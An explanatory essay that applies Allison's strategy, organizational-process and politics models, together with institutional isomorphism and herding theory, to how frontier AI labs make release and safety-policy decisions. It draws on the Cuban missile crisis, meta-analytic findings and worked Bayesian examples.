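# Explaining frontier AI lab decisions as strategy, organizational momentum or imitation

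## Three explanations of one decision: strategy, routine and internal politics

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies decide when to release a model, how much to test it first, what to promise the public and when to hold something back. Anyone who wants to change those decisions needs some explanation of how the companies make them now. Political scientists and sociologists developed several such explanations in the twentieth century, mostly for governments, armies and ordinary firms, and they also apply to AI companies with some changes.

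An early decision by OpenAI shows how the three explanations differ. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word, but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps, and the full one in November. The public facts fit all three explanations. OpenAI may have weighed the risks and benefits and chosen a staged release as the best way to reach its goal, whether that was public safety or, as some researchers suspected at the time, publicity. It may have been following an earlier commitment, since it had warned in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Or some of the staff may have wanted openness and others restraint, and the staged release was a compromise between them.

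The three explanations lead to different policy advice, so a regulator who relies on the wrong one can put great effort into a measure that has no effect. If labs act strategically, a fine or a liability rule works by changing their calculation. If labs run on routines, a fine may do little until someone rewrites the release checklist, and it works better to add a test to the checklist and assign someone to run it. If decisions result from internal bargaining, an outsider does most by strengthening particular people, for instance by giving a safety committee a formal veto or legally protecting employees who object.

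Much of the evidence about labs comes from two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests and risks. Outsiders can at least compare what a lab promised before the tests with what it reported after them.

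### Allison and the blockade of Cuba

The classic comparison of such explanations concerns the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, known as ExCom, and after a week of secret argument announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) asked why the United States had chosen a blockade and gave three answers, each based on different assumptions about what a government is. He turned the paper into a journal article in 1969 and a book in 1971. Allison and Zelikow (1999) rewrote the book, *Essence of Decision*, after the tapes of Kennedy's meetings and a good part of the Soviet files became available.

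Allison thought that most people already use one of the three models without noticing. People who ask why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba are treating many ministries, officers and committees as one person with a purpose. People who ask why OpenAI held back GPT-2 are treating a company the same way. Allison compared them to a spectator who sees the moves of a chess game on a screen but never sees the players. The spectator will naturally assume there is one player with a plan. After several games, the spectator might start to suspect that each group of pieces moves by its own fixed routine, or that several people share control of the pieces and bargain over every move. Allison called these possibilities Model I, Model II and Model III, but plainer names are the strategy, momentum and politics models.

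### The strategy model

The strategic explanation treats a decision as a single choice by the whole nation. The analyst assumes that the nation has one set of goals, one list of perceived alternatives and one estimate of what would follow from each, and that it picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest. The analyst then infers from the act a goal that it served best. This involves what the economist Thomas Schelling called "vicarious problem solving", which means working out what would be sensible from the nation's position and checking the answer against official statements and the details of what happened. As an option's disadvantages grow or its chance of success falls, the nation should become less likely to choose it.

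The model explains well why the United States chose a blockade over the five other options that the ExCom discussed. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place. Diplomacy would have given Soviet crews time to make them operational. A secret offer to Fidel Castro would have been pointless, because Soviet troops controlled the weapons. An invasion would have sent American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would have killed Russians, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. The blockade's worst fault was that it did nothing about the missiles already on the island. But it let the United States show resolve without firing first and keep heavier measures in reserve. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and took place in waters that the American navy dominated.

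That statement of the reasons is hard to fault, but a clever analyst can find a goal to fit almost any act. Allison describes one good defence against this. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union, wanted to know why Moscow had sent the missiles, so they took the possible motives one at a time and checked each against the details. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, for example, because a probe would hardly have required the expensive and conspicuous intermediate-range missiles that the Soviets were installing alongside the medium-range ones.

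*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) makes a different criticism, that Allison made the strategy model too weak to compete. His rational actor tends to have one overriding goal, considers one moment in time, faces no uncertainty and has no formal way of thinking about how the other side will reply, which is the strangest omission for a nuclear crisis. Real calculation involves several goals, more than one point in time, uncertainty and the other side's replies. For example, a government can care about both the nuclear balance and Cuba's defence, and a choice that is second best for each goal may be the best for both together.

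The missing opponent matters most, because when the outcome also depends on an opponent, a player's act may not reveal the outcome they want. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Call the payoff from defecting against a cooperator *T*, from mutual cooperation *R*, from mutual defection *P*, and from cooperating against a defector *S*, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and receive *P*, although both would have preferred *R*. An observer who assumed that they wanted this outcome because they reached it would be wrong about both of them. Two labs that would each prefer three more months of testing can rush their releases for the same reason.

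Calculation can also produce surprise. Bendor and Hammond imagine a game in which the United States inspects Cuba either intensively or casually and the Soviet Union either installs missiles or holds back. The American payoff is 1 for an intensive search that finds missiles, 2 for a casual look when there are none, and −1 for an intensive search that finds nothing or a casual look that misses missiles. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the United States inspects intensively, the Soviets do better to hold back; if they hold back, the United States does better to inspect casually; and if it inspects casually, the Soviets do better to install. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize their choices. If *q* is the probability that the Soviets install, the United States is indifferent when *q* − (1 − *q*) = −*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 3/5. With these invented numbers, a rational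 Soviet government installs missiles three times in five and a rational American one sometimes inspects only casually, so being surprised doesn't prove that a government blundered.

The following chapters use this stronger version of the strategy model. In it, the lab has several goals (revenue, talent, reputation, safety as its leaders understand it), cares about the future as well as the present quarter, is unsure of the facts and expects rivals to respond. This added complexity also makes the model easier to fit to any outcome, so evidence for the goals needs to come from somewhere other than the decision they are supposed to explain, such as earlier statements, budgets, or what the same lab did when the same goals favored the opposite choice.

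### The momentum model

Allison's second model, organizational process, treats a government as a set of "semi-feudal, loosely allied organizations", each with its own job and habits. The unit of analysis is an output of one of these organizations. Large numbers of people can act together only if they follow standard procedures, and an organization can do on short notice only what it has rehearsed. Leaders choose among these rehearsed options. They can disturb the organizations beneath them but, in Allison's view, cannot control them in any detail. When Tsar Nicholas II faced war in 1914, he could choose only full mobilization or none, because his army had no working procedure for a partial one.

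The analyst explains an act by finding the routine that was already producing something very similar the day before. The evidence comes from manuals, budgets, staffing, reporting lines and past behaviour. The prediction is that tomorrow will look like today, with small changes. Organizations will also continue a programme after its costs exceed its benefits, and will perform badly when a leader asks for something unfamiliar. Allison expected sharp breaks mainly after a crisis or an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand change and new people replace the old. His favourite illustration of persistent routine was Pearl Harbor. The American fleet commander in the Pacific had received a war warning and other alarming reports by 7 December 1941, but the navy still followed its usual routine that morning.

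The model explains a part of the Cuban crisis that is puzzling from the president's point of view. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone, but it was not among the options they were given. The Air Force, which was asked to draw up the strike, already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro. It proposed around 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo. Its planners had also classed the missiles as mobile, so some might move before the bombs fell, and on 21 October the general in charge told Kennedy that he could guarantee no better than 90 percent effectiveness. In the second week, civilian experts reviewed the question and found that moving one of the missiles took six days. The surgical strike became an option again, but by then the blockade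 was in force.

How much this mattered is debatable. Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, doubted that a better estimate would have changed the outcome. Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and the president had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs landing of 1961 to discount military optimism. The 85 low-level reconnaissance flights after the announcement also suggested to Krasner that the intelligence agencies were not sure they had found every missile. On this reading, the Air Force's routine limited the president's options but did not determine which one he chose.

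Krasner also disputed a smaller point, Allison's explanation for the delay in discovering the missiles. An intelligence committee approved a flight over western Cuba on 4 October, but a plane didn't get there until 14 October. Allison blamed the ten-day delay on a quarrel between the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency over whose pilots should fly. Krasner attributed only about five days to the quarrel, because an attempt on 9 October had apparently failed when the engine cut out, and bad weather followed. A better example for the momentum model is an agent's report that arrived too late because delivery was routinely slow, not because anyone blundered or schemed. The agent saw the rear end of a strategic missile in Cuba on 12 September. Reports of this kind normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on 21 September, two days after the intelligence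 chiefs had met and concluded that the Soviets would not send such missiles.

The ideas behind the model came from the study of business and administration. Herbert Simon and James March argued that people are boundedly rational, meaning that they have limited attention, information and ability to calculate, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) described how division of labour and stored procedures let people with these limits accomplish large tasks. Richard Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treated the firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its goals. They limit conflict by attending to goals one at a time, so production can smooth its schedule one month and sales can please a customer the next without anyone having to rank the two. When a problem appears, people look for a remedy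 close to the symptom and to what they already do. A lab might respond to a safety complaint by adding a filter in spring, then respond to a complaint about excessive refusals by loosening the filter in summer, without ever deciding how much safety it would trade for fewer refusals.

Cyert and March explain why firms change little from day to day. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, in a 1984 article on structural inertia, explained why such firms survive. Customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires a structure that reproduces itself from day to day, and such a structure resists change. By Hannan and Freeman's definition, an organization is inert when its core features (mission, lines of authority, basic technology and market strategy) change more slowly than the world around it. This definition suits AI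 companies rather well. Even a lab that reorganizes twice a year can be inert in this sense, because its safety procedures can still be permanently out of date if its models' abilities and its rivals' behaviour change every two months.

Change can become a routine, with people who know how to do it and a budget that assumes it will happen. In a 1991 study of American airlines, Dawn Kelly and Terry Amburgey found that airlines that had made a particular kind of strategic change were more likely to make the same kind again. They called this momentum. It allows the routine model to account for frontier labs that keep changing, as well as for organizations that stand still. If a company releases a new product every few months, its next release needs less explanation than a missed one would.

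It also answers part of Krasner's objection that routines cannot account for abrupt policy changes, such as President Nixon's opening to China in 1972. Momentum can explain fast movement in a familiar direction but not a reversal, at least without a crisis beforehand. It is better to count unprovoked reversals as evidence against the model than to stretch the model to fit them.

Bendor and Hammond found a deeper fault, which is that Allison wrongly inferred simple, predictable behaviour from simple rules. For example, if each value is 3.7 times the previous value times one minus the previous value, a start of 0.4 gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.8605 and 0.4441, and the sequence never settles down, even though the rule has no randomness in it. Real organizations are harder still to predict because they have hundreds of rules, several of which may apply to the same case. Limited people also don't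 necessarily make a limited organization. If each of *n* independent teams has a probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 94 percent for four teams with even odds. March and Simon had admired routines for what they make possible, whereas Allison, who measured organizations against a perfectly rational ideal, mostly saw how routines constrain them.

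The momentum model, which attributes a decision to habit, is of little use unless the analyst can name the routine, show that it existed before the decision and say what triggers it. "Company culture" usually doesn't meet these conditions, but a release calendar, a standard set of tests with pass marks, a contract with a delivery date and a published framework all do.

### The politics model

The third model treats the leadership as a group of individuals. Allison called it bureaucratic politics, and in the book governmental politics. Its unit of analysis is the political outcome that emerges when several people with different jobs, information and stakes share the power to decide. Their stakes include the national interest as each sees it and the interests of a department, a favourite project and a career. Power comes from formal position, from the skill and will to use it, and from what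 other people believe about both. Established channels determine who takes part. Explaining a decision means showing who wanted what, who had the means to get it and what bargain they reached. The result may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

The internal politics explanation typically predicts that people's positions on an issue follow from their posts. As Allison put it, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Evidence for this explanation is the hardest of the three to get, because written records leave out the bargaining or make it look tidier than it was. The analyst therefore relies on interviewing participants before their memories fade, and each participant saw only part of the bargaining.

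The model best explains how, in October 1962, a president who began the week wanting an air strike ended it with a blockade. On Tuesday 16 October, President Kennedy spoke of going in by air and wiping the missiles out. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the missiles changed little militarily ("a missile is a missile"), but once it was clear that the president wanted a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback and would not give it up. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and his brother to the Japanese prime minister. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, joined them. By the time the president returned from a campaign trip to Connecticut on Wednesday evening, the three people he trusted most supported the blockade, while the military chiefs, the head of the CIA and the former Secretary of State Dean Acheson supported a strike.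 Allison thought Kennedy was put off more by who supported the strike than by their arguments. Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday evening.

Politics had also ruled out the quiet options before the week began. In September, under attack from Republicans ahead of the congressional elections, Kennedy had tried to calm the public by distinguishing defensive Soviet weapons in Cuba from offensive ones and publicly promising to act against any offensive weapons. After that promise, he could not easily treat the missiles as a minor matter when the photographs arrived, though McNamara's first analysis suggested that they had little military importance.

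Krasner criticized this model more than the others. He argued that the president differs from the other players because he appoints most of them, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who persists in disagreeing. Robert Kennedy mattered in the crisis because the president wanted him there; being Attorney General gave him no claim to a part in it. Even Allison's own evidence counts against the rule that officials' views depend on their posts. The Secretary of Defense was among the doves, Acheson held no post, and Sorensen was loyal to the president personally. Krasner thought departments make their own policy only where the president is not paying attention.

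Krasner also objected on moral grounds. If bureaucratic machinery makes the decisions, nobody is to blame and voters have no reason to remove anyone from office. Leaders may find it convenient to look ineffectual rather than wicked. The same worry applies to companies that explain a bad release as a failure of process. But by Krasner's own argument, a leader who picks the staff, sets the procedures and chooses what to ignore is responsible for what the staff and procedures produce. Critics can trace a decision to a routine or a quarrel to learn where to look next, and still hold the person at the top responsible.

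Bendor and Hammond agreed that Allison had neglected hierarchy, and called the politics model an "analytical kitchen sink" with so many variables that almost nothing follows from them. They also distinguished argument from bargaining. People who share a goal can fight bitterly over how to reach it, and much of the ExCom's debate may have been of that kind. Two researchers who both want a safe release can disagree just as fiercely about what a test result means. Bendor and Hammond added that a boss has to bargain with subordinates only when they have allies outside the organization or know things the boss does not. By this standard, Kennedy's move from air strike to blockade looks more like the result of persuasion than of a deal, because he could have overruled everyone.

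Krasner's objection also applies to labs, because a lab's chief executive appoints most of the people involved in its decisions. But the conditions for bargaining are often present. Boards can dismiss chief executives, investors can withhold money, and senior researchers have technical knowledge that their managers lack and can take it to a competitor. A politics model of labs should therefore include hierarchy. Analysts using it would identify who can block or reverse a decision and where their power comes from, and would expect the decision to change when that power changes.

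This also helps to separate politics from momentum, which Bendor and Hammond found surprisingly hard to do. They sorted models by whether there are one or many decision-makers, whether goals agree or conflict, whether people are fully or only partly rational, and whether information is complete. The strategy model fit clearly into one category, but the other two could both fall into the same one, with many partly rational people, conflicting goals and incomplete information. A workable way to separate them is to ask whether new people in the same posts would have done the same thing. If so, the routine explains the decision; if the outcome depended on who held the posts and who backed them, politics does.

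### Allison's facts

Not every detail of the case history behind all this has proved reliable. Allison and Zelikow say new evidence showed that some of the first edition's explanations were incorrect and others were insufficient. The most famous correction concerns the end of the crisis. In the strategy account of 1968, trading American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba was out of the question, since the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions. In fact, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove the Jupiters and kept the promise secret for years. Allison also inferred from the position of one boarded freighter that the navy had not moved its blockade line closer to Cuba, despite Kennedy's order, but he warned even at the time that this reconstruction was somewhat speculative.

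The second edition also revised the theory. It added psychology and game theory to the strategy model and renamed the momentum model "organizational behavior", which now gave more weight to how organizations expand what leaders can do before they limit it. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the conceptual problems of the old one.

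The three questions are still useful even though early accounts of the 1962 crisis got facts wrong. Those accounts came largely from Kennedy's own circle, and correcting them took decades and a set of secret recordings. Public information about recent decisions at AI companies also comes from people with something at stake, through company statements, leaks, interviews and lawsuits. This is most damaging to the politics model, which depends most on private conversations. Routines leave more evidence. Even Krasner, who conceded very little to Allison on how Kennedy chose the blockade, found him more convincing on how the armed forces carried it out. The navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president and his advisers knew of any contact with Soviet ships. Similarly, an explanation of why a lab adopted a safety policy may not explain how it runs the tests the policy calls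 for.

Allison's models also explain little when a lab adopts a policy chiefly because other labs have one, a process sociologists call institutional isomorphism. The models attribute decisions to causes inside the organization or to its contest with an opponent.

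## Imitation between organizations, and how to tell the explanations apart

Organizations often come to resemble each other because those that do things badly lose out to competitors. Every frontier lab trains very large neural networks on very large amounts of data because the method works, and a lab that refused to use it would fall behind. Institutional isomorphism is the similarity that arises when organizations adopt a structure or policy because investors, governments, peers or their own professional staff think a proper organization should have it, whether or not it improves results. The imitation model applies this idea to labs.

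### Pressure from above, from peers and from the profession

In *The iron cage revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000, first published in 1983) asked what makes organizations so similar. They thought the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force making organizations more bureaucratic, and that managers who each try sensibly to improve their own organization end up making all of them more alike.

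DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organizations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organization depends on, such as a government that passes a law or a customer who buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from professional staff, who learn the same ideas about good practice in the same degree courses and associations and bring them to whichever employer hires them.

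*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of research on these pressures. In one of its examples of coercion, American employers responded to equal employment laws by changing their formal structures and only later their practices, and they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. In an example of mimicry, researchers followed an elite bank's benchmarking and found that it copied very prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. Copying the executives' former firms could as easily be a result of normative pressure, since the executives presumably brought their professional habits with them. The same ambiguity arises when a lab hires a safety researcher from a competitor and soon afterwards runs the competitor's tests.

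### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

DiMaggio and Powell also offered a dozen hypotheses about when organizations should become more alike. They expected an organization to resemble the ones it depends on, and a field to become more alike when it relies on a few similar sources of support. Frontier labs meet this condition because they need enormous amounts of computing power and get most of it from a few companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's main early backer, Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, and Google owns Google DeepMind. The consequences of this dependence are less clear. A cloud company wants a lab to pay its bills but may have no opinion about how the lab tests for biological risks. Governments are a likelier source of coercive pressure on safety policy, because they buy from the labs, can regulate them, and run institutes that test some models before release.

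Organizations should also copy each other more when their technology is uncertain. Frontier AI labs have fairly good methods for predicting how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, but no settled method for showing that a model is safe. Imitation should therefore explain more about their safety policies than about their training methods. Ambiguous goals should increase copying too. A mission such as making sure that AI benefits all of humanity is very ambiguous, although the labs also have clearer goals, such as revenue targets.

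The remaining conditions fit frontier labs better. DiMaggio and Powell expected practices to spread faster when there are few visible alternatives to copy, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier. They also expected organizations to be more alike when their managers belong to the same professional networks. Lab researchers come from the same graduate programmes, attend the same conferences and often move between employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of the largest developers have belonged to the same trade association since 2023.

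However, a field can meet all these conditions without its members copying each other much, and there is less direct evidence from AI companies. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American startups that had raised less than $50 million or had not got beyond their second major funding round. Many thought "AI" was a vague marketing term but used it because it gave them credibility with investors and clients. They tried to keep their own scientific standards in their daily work. Frontier labs are much larger and can more easily turn down an investor, so the finding applies to them only loosely.

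The sociologist Beckert (2010) argues that each of the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell use to explain why organizations become alike can also make them diverge. Two governments, for example, could demand different things of the labs in their countries, or safety researchers could split into two schools that favour different employers. An analyst who assumes that labs are similar will miss these cases, so similarity needs to be measured.

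### Policies on paper

Adopting a policy is much easier than following it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organizations often adopt policies without following them. An organization gains support by having the structures that outsiders expect. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and different outsiders expect incompatible things. If managers enforced every rule, the work would suffer and the contradictions would become public. So they keep the formal structure, let people work informally, and avoid checking too closely how the two differ. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

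A gap between formal policy and practice has recognizable signs. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals and rarely check it. They count activities instead of results. Hospitals, as Meyer and Rowan put it, "treat, not cure, patients." Inspections become ceremonies. None of this requires anyone to lie. Staff who believe in the organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and Meyer and Rowan thought the resulting confidence was "in no way fraudulent". A gap between a lab's safety policy and its practice is therefore poor evidence that its leaders never meant the policy.

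The harder a product is for outsiders to judge, the more decoupling we should expect. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can condemn one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A lab's product resembles the car in some ways and the graduate in others. Programmers can find out in an afternoon whether a new model writes better code, but not whether the lab searched thoroughly for dangerous abilities or whether its security would stop a skilled thief. Decoupling should therefore be more common in safety work. Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite varied practices, so labs' published safety policies should be more alike than their actual testing.

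Large companies may be especially prone to this. *Symbolic gaps in environmental strategies* draws on a meta-analysis of research on firm size and corporate environmental policy. It argues that powerful firms are more likely to seek credit for symbolic measures, and that the resulting gaps last where self-regulation is weakly monitored. Frontier labs are powerful and have largely regulated themselves.

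Decoupling can also be a calculated choice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that an organization facing harmful or inconsistent demands may reasonably conform on paper and carry on as before. Such an organization has to avoid or control scrutiny, so a lab's refusal to let independent inspectors choose what to examine may be a sign of decoupling, but it would fit a strategic lab as well as an imitative one. Winecoff and Watkins use the management scholar Christine Oliver's longer list of responses to outside pressure: organizations can comply, compromise, avoid, defy or manipulate. A lab that helps write the standard by which regulators will later judge it is manipulating, in Oliver's sense, and its apparent compliance may be the result of successful lobbying.

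### When copying is calculated

Copying other labs can itself be a good strategy, which economists call rational herding. A lab may copy others because it can learn something about what works from their choices, or because being wrong alone would hurt it more than being wrong along with everyone else.

Abhijit Banerjee worked out the informational version in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year. Suppose labs decide one after another whether to adopt a new safety test, which at the start is as likely to be worth adopting as not. Each lab runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. It can see what earlier labs chose but not their trial results. The first lab follows its own trial. The second lab makes the same choice as the first if its own trial supports that choice. If its trial disagrees, the evidence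 is evenly balanced and the lab tosses a coin.

Now suppose that the first two labs adopted the test but the third lab's trial was unfavourable. If the test is worth adopting, the first lab adopts it with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85, so the chance that both do is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If the test is not worth adopting, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. The third lab's unfavourable result has a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The probability that adoption is right is therefore

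(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.1785 / 0.315 ≈ 0.57.

The third lab should adopt the test despite its own unfavourable trial. It would also have adopted the test after a favourable trial, so the fourth lab learns nothing from its choice and is in the same position as the third. Every later lab copies too, which economists call a cascade.

In this example the labs end up in the wrong cascade about a quarter of the time (0.195 / 0.79), only slightly better than the 30 percent error rate of a lab that trusts its own trial. If eleven labs shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. The cascade is also fragile, because it rests on two labs' trials. If the third lab published its unfavourable result, a fourth lab that also got an unfavourable result would put the chance that adoption is right at only 0.36, and would decline.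 Labs that keep a practice for appearances should be much less likely to drop it when unfavourable results are published.

Reputation can make herding sensible even when everyone knows that the common practice is inferior. In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who follow the crowd to protect their reputations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry's usual safety test misses a serious problem 10 percent of the time and a lab's own test misses one 5 percent of the time. After a failure, the lab loses 10 units if it used the usual test and 30 if it used its own, because critics and courts will ask why it departed from normal practice. The expected loss is 1 unit with the usual test and 1.5 with its own, so the lab does better with the usual test even though that test misses more problems. Meyer and Rowan had similarly observed that using accepted techniques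 protects an organization from claims of negligence.

Herding and institutional imitation are hard to tell apart when all we know is that a lab adopted a practice. They should differ in what leads the lab to drop it later. A lab that was herding copied others for information, so it should drop the practice on learning that it doesn't work, whereas a lab engaged in institutional imitation copied for protection and should drop the practice once the penalty for standing out is small.

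### How well the theory holds up

The theory of isomorphism is famous, but the measured effects are small. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined 234 effect sizes from 51 studies. They expressed each relationship as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and corrected for measurement and sampling error. The last column below gives the range they estimated would contain 80 percent of the true correlations across settings.

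| Relationship | Effect sizes | Average correlation | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and similarity | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic pressure and similarity | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative pressure and similarity | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Similarity and substantive gains (such as efficiency) | 34 | 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.63 |
| Similarity and symbolic gains (such as reputation) | 16 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.28 |

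Heugens and Lander reported "strong support" for mimetic pressure, but the effect they found was consistent rather than large. It was positive almost everywhere, but it was no larger than the normative effect, and a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in similarity. They also concluded that conformity brings symbolic but not substantive gains, although in their own table the average substantive gain is larger and varies much more from one setting to another.

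Heugens and Lander (2009) revised their 2007 analysis in *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* and reached what look like opposite conclusions. They found that social structure has a weak influence on organizations and that conformity improves both symbolic and substantive performance. There were already signs of this in the 2007 numbers. Most of the apparent reversal probably comes from judging the effects by their size instead of their consistency, and size matters more for explaining a particular decision. The performance results also don't prove that conformity helps, because successful firms may have more money to spend on conforming.

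In the working paper, firms' policies tended to follow what many others did (a correlation of 0.08) but hardly at all what had produced good results for others (0.01). This fits poorly with the idea that firms were copying in order to learn. Dependence on others for resources was correlated with similar policies (0.21) but barely with similar structures (0.002). Shared professional credentials had the strongest correlation with similar policies (0.31), but this is based on only seven effect sizes. Effects were smaller in private organizations and in the United States, where most of the best-known frontier labs are. They were also smaller in studies that followed organizations over time than in studies of a single point in time, so some of the similarity found in the single-point studies may have other causes.

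Researchers' choice of what to study may also have distorted the picture. In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein found that researchers using DiMaggio and Powell's article had concentrated on mimetic pressure and neglected coercive and normative pressure. Researchers who measure only mimicry will tend to attribute whatever spreads to it. If five labs adopt the same policy after a government privately asks them to, a researcher who looks only at the dates will see four labs copying the first.

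Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out a more basic problem, which is that most studies assume organizations in a field become more alike and then look for the reason. The few studies that measure similarity itself have mixed results. College textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology, while American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured. Among British public organizations, researchers found high isomorphism when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that the theory needs more work before anyone can properly falsify it. For labs, it is sensible to start by treating imitation as a possible explanation for any given decision, but one that needs specific evidence beyond the fact that other labs did the same thing.

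### Observations that separate the four models

Evidence is useful here if an analyst would expect it under one model but not another. The table gives rough expectations for five kinds of observation.

| Observation | Strategy | Momentum | Politics | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the decision | After costs, benefits or a rival's position change | On the usual schedule or at a fixed trigger | After power shifts inside the lab | After respected peers act or an outside body makes a demand |
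| Response to changed incentives | Quick change | Little change until someone rewrites the routine | Change if it strengthens one faction | Little change until peers move |
| Copying where a practice has no use | Rare, unless it protects the lab's reputation | Rare, though the lab's own outdated practices persist | Only where it gives an insider staff or authority | Common |
| Gap between paper and practice | Where keeping the promise is costly and inspection is weak | Where old habits outlast a new policy | Where opponents of the policy run the work | Lasting, and similar across labs |
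| Splits among insiders | Mostly about facts and forecasts | Few, and with little effect | Along lines of post and interest, and decisive | Few about adopting, more about carrying it out |

Timing is the weakest of these tests, because a strategic lab also reacts to its rivals. If one lab releases a model a week after another, it may be copying or trying not to lose customers. Useless copying is a much better test. If a lab whose models produce only text adopts a competitor's rules on generating images, it is very unlikely to be solving a problem of its own. Testing how a lab responds to incentives works best when the incentives change but other labs don't change their behavior, since a strategic lab should then act and an imitative one should wait.

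Each model can also explain a different part of the same decision. A lab might adopt a safety policy because its peers have one, settle the wording through an internal dispute, and then carry it out by adding a line to an existing checklist. So it helps to ask separately why the lab acted, why it chose those terms, and why it carried them out the way it did.

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observation should change their mind about two competing explanations. They multiply the odds of the first explanation against the second by the probability of the observation if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

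Suppose that imitation and strategy start out equally likely as explanations of a lab's new policy, and that the lab adopted it within a year of its rivals. If this timing had a probability of 0.9 under imitation and 0.6 under strategy, the odds become 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 1 in favor of imitation. The probability of imitation rises only from 50 to 60 percent, because the timing was also likely under strategy. Suppose instead that the analyst finds a copied rule with no use at the lab, which had a probability of 0.5 under imitation and 0.1 under strategy. The odds become 5 to 1, and the probability of imitation rises to 83 percent, even though there was only an even chance of finding such a rule under imitation.

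Failing to find evidence also counts, sometimes more than finding it. If the lab had not adopted the policy within a year, the odds would be 0.1 to 0.4, and the probability of imitation would fall to 20 percent. Late adoption is therefore fairly strong evidence against imitation, even though prompt adoption is only weak evidence for it. Finding no useless copying would lower the probability less, to about 36 percent, provided that the search was good enough to have found some.

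Multiplying many such ratios together justifies near certainty only if the observations are independent given each explanation. Three newspaper stories that rely on the same former employee are closer to one observation than to three.

### How the sources distort the picture

A company's own statements are biased towards the strategy model, because executives and press officers write them after the decision and present it as a considered choice. Companies don't announce that they released a model in May because they released the last one in February. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the announcement is also part of the formal structure, so analysts need other evidence to learn what happened in practice.

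Leaks skew the evidence toward the politics model, because people are more likely to talk to reporters when they have lost an argument, fear losing one or want to damage a colleague, and reporters would rather cover disputes than routine procedures. A leaked dispute is often weaker evidence than it seems, because large companies have many disputes and an analyst should expect to hear of one whichever model is true. It is more useful to check whether the decision changed when the balance of power did.

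Court records are better in some ways, since they can include dated messages and testimony under oath. But lawyers request and present evidence to win the case. Many cases depend on what executives knew and intended, so the lawyers look for deliberate choices, and the evidence again favors the strategy model. A dispute between founders or with a former employee will instead produce plenty of evidence of internal politics. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also stop writing things down, which makes the most sensitive decisions the hardest to reconstruct.

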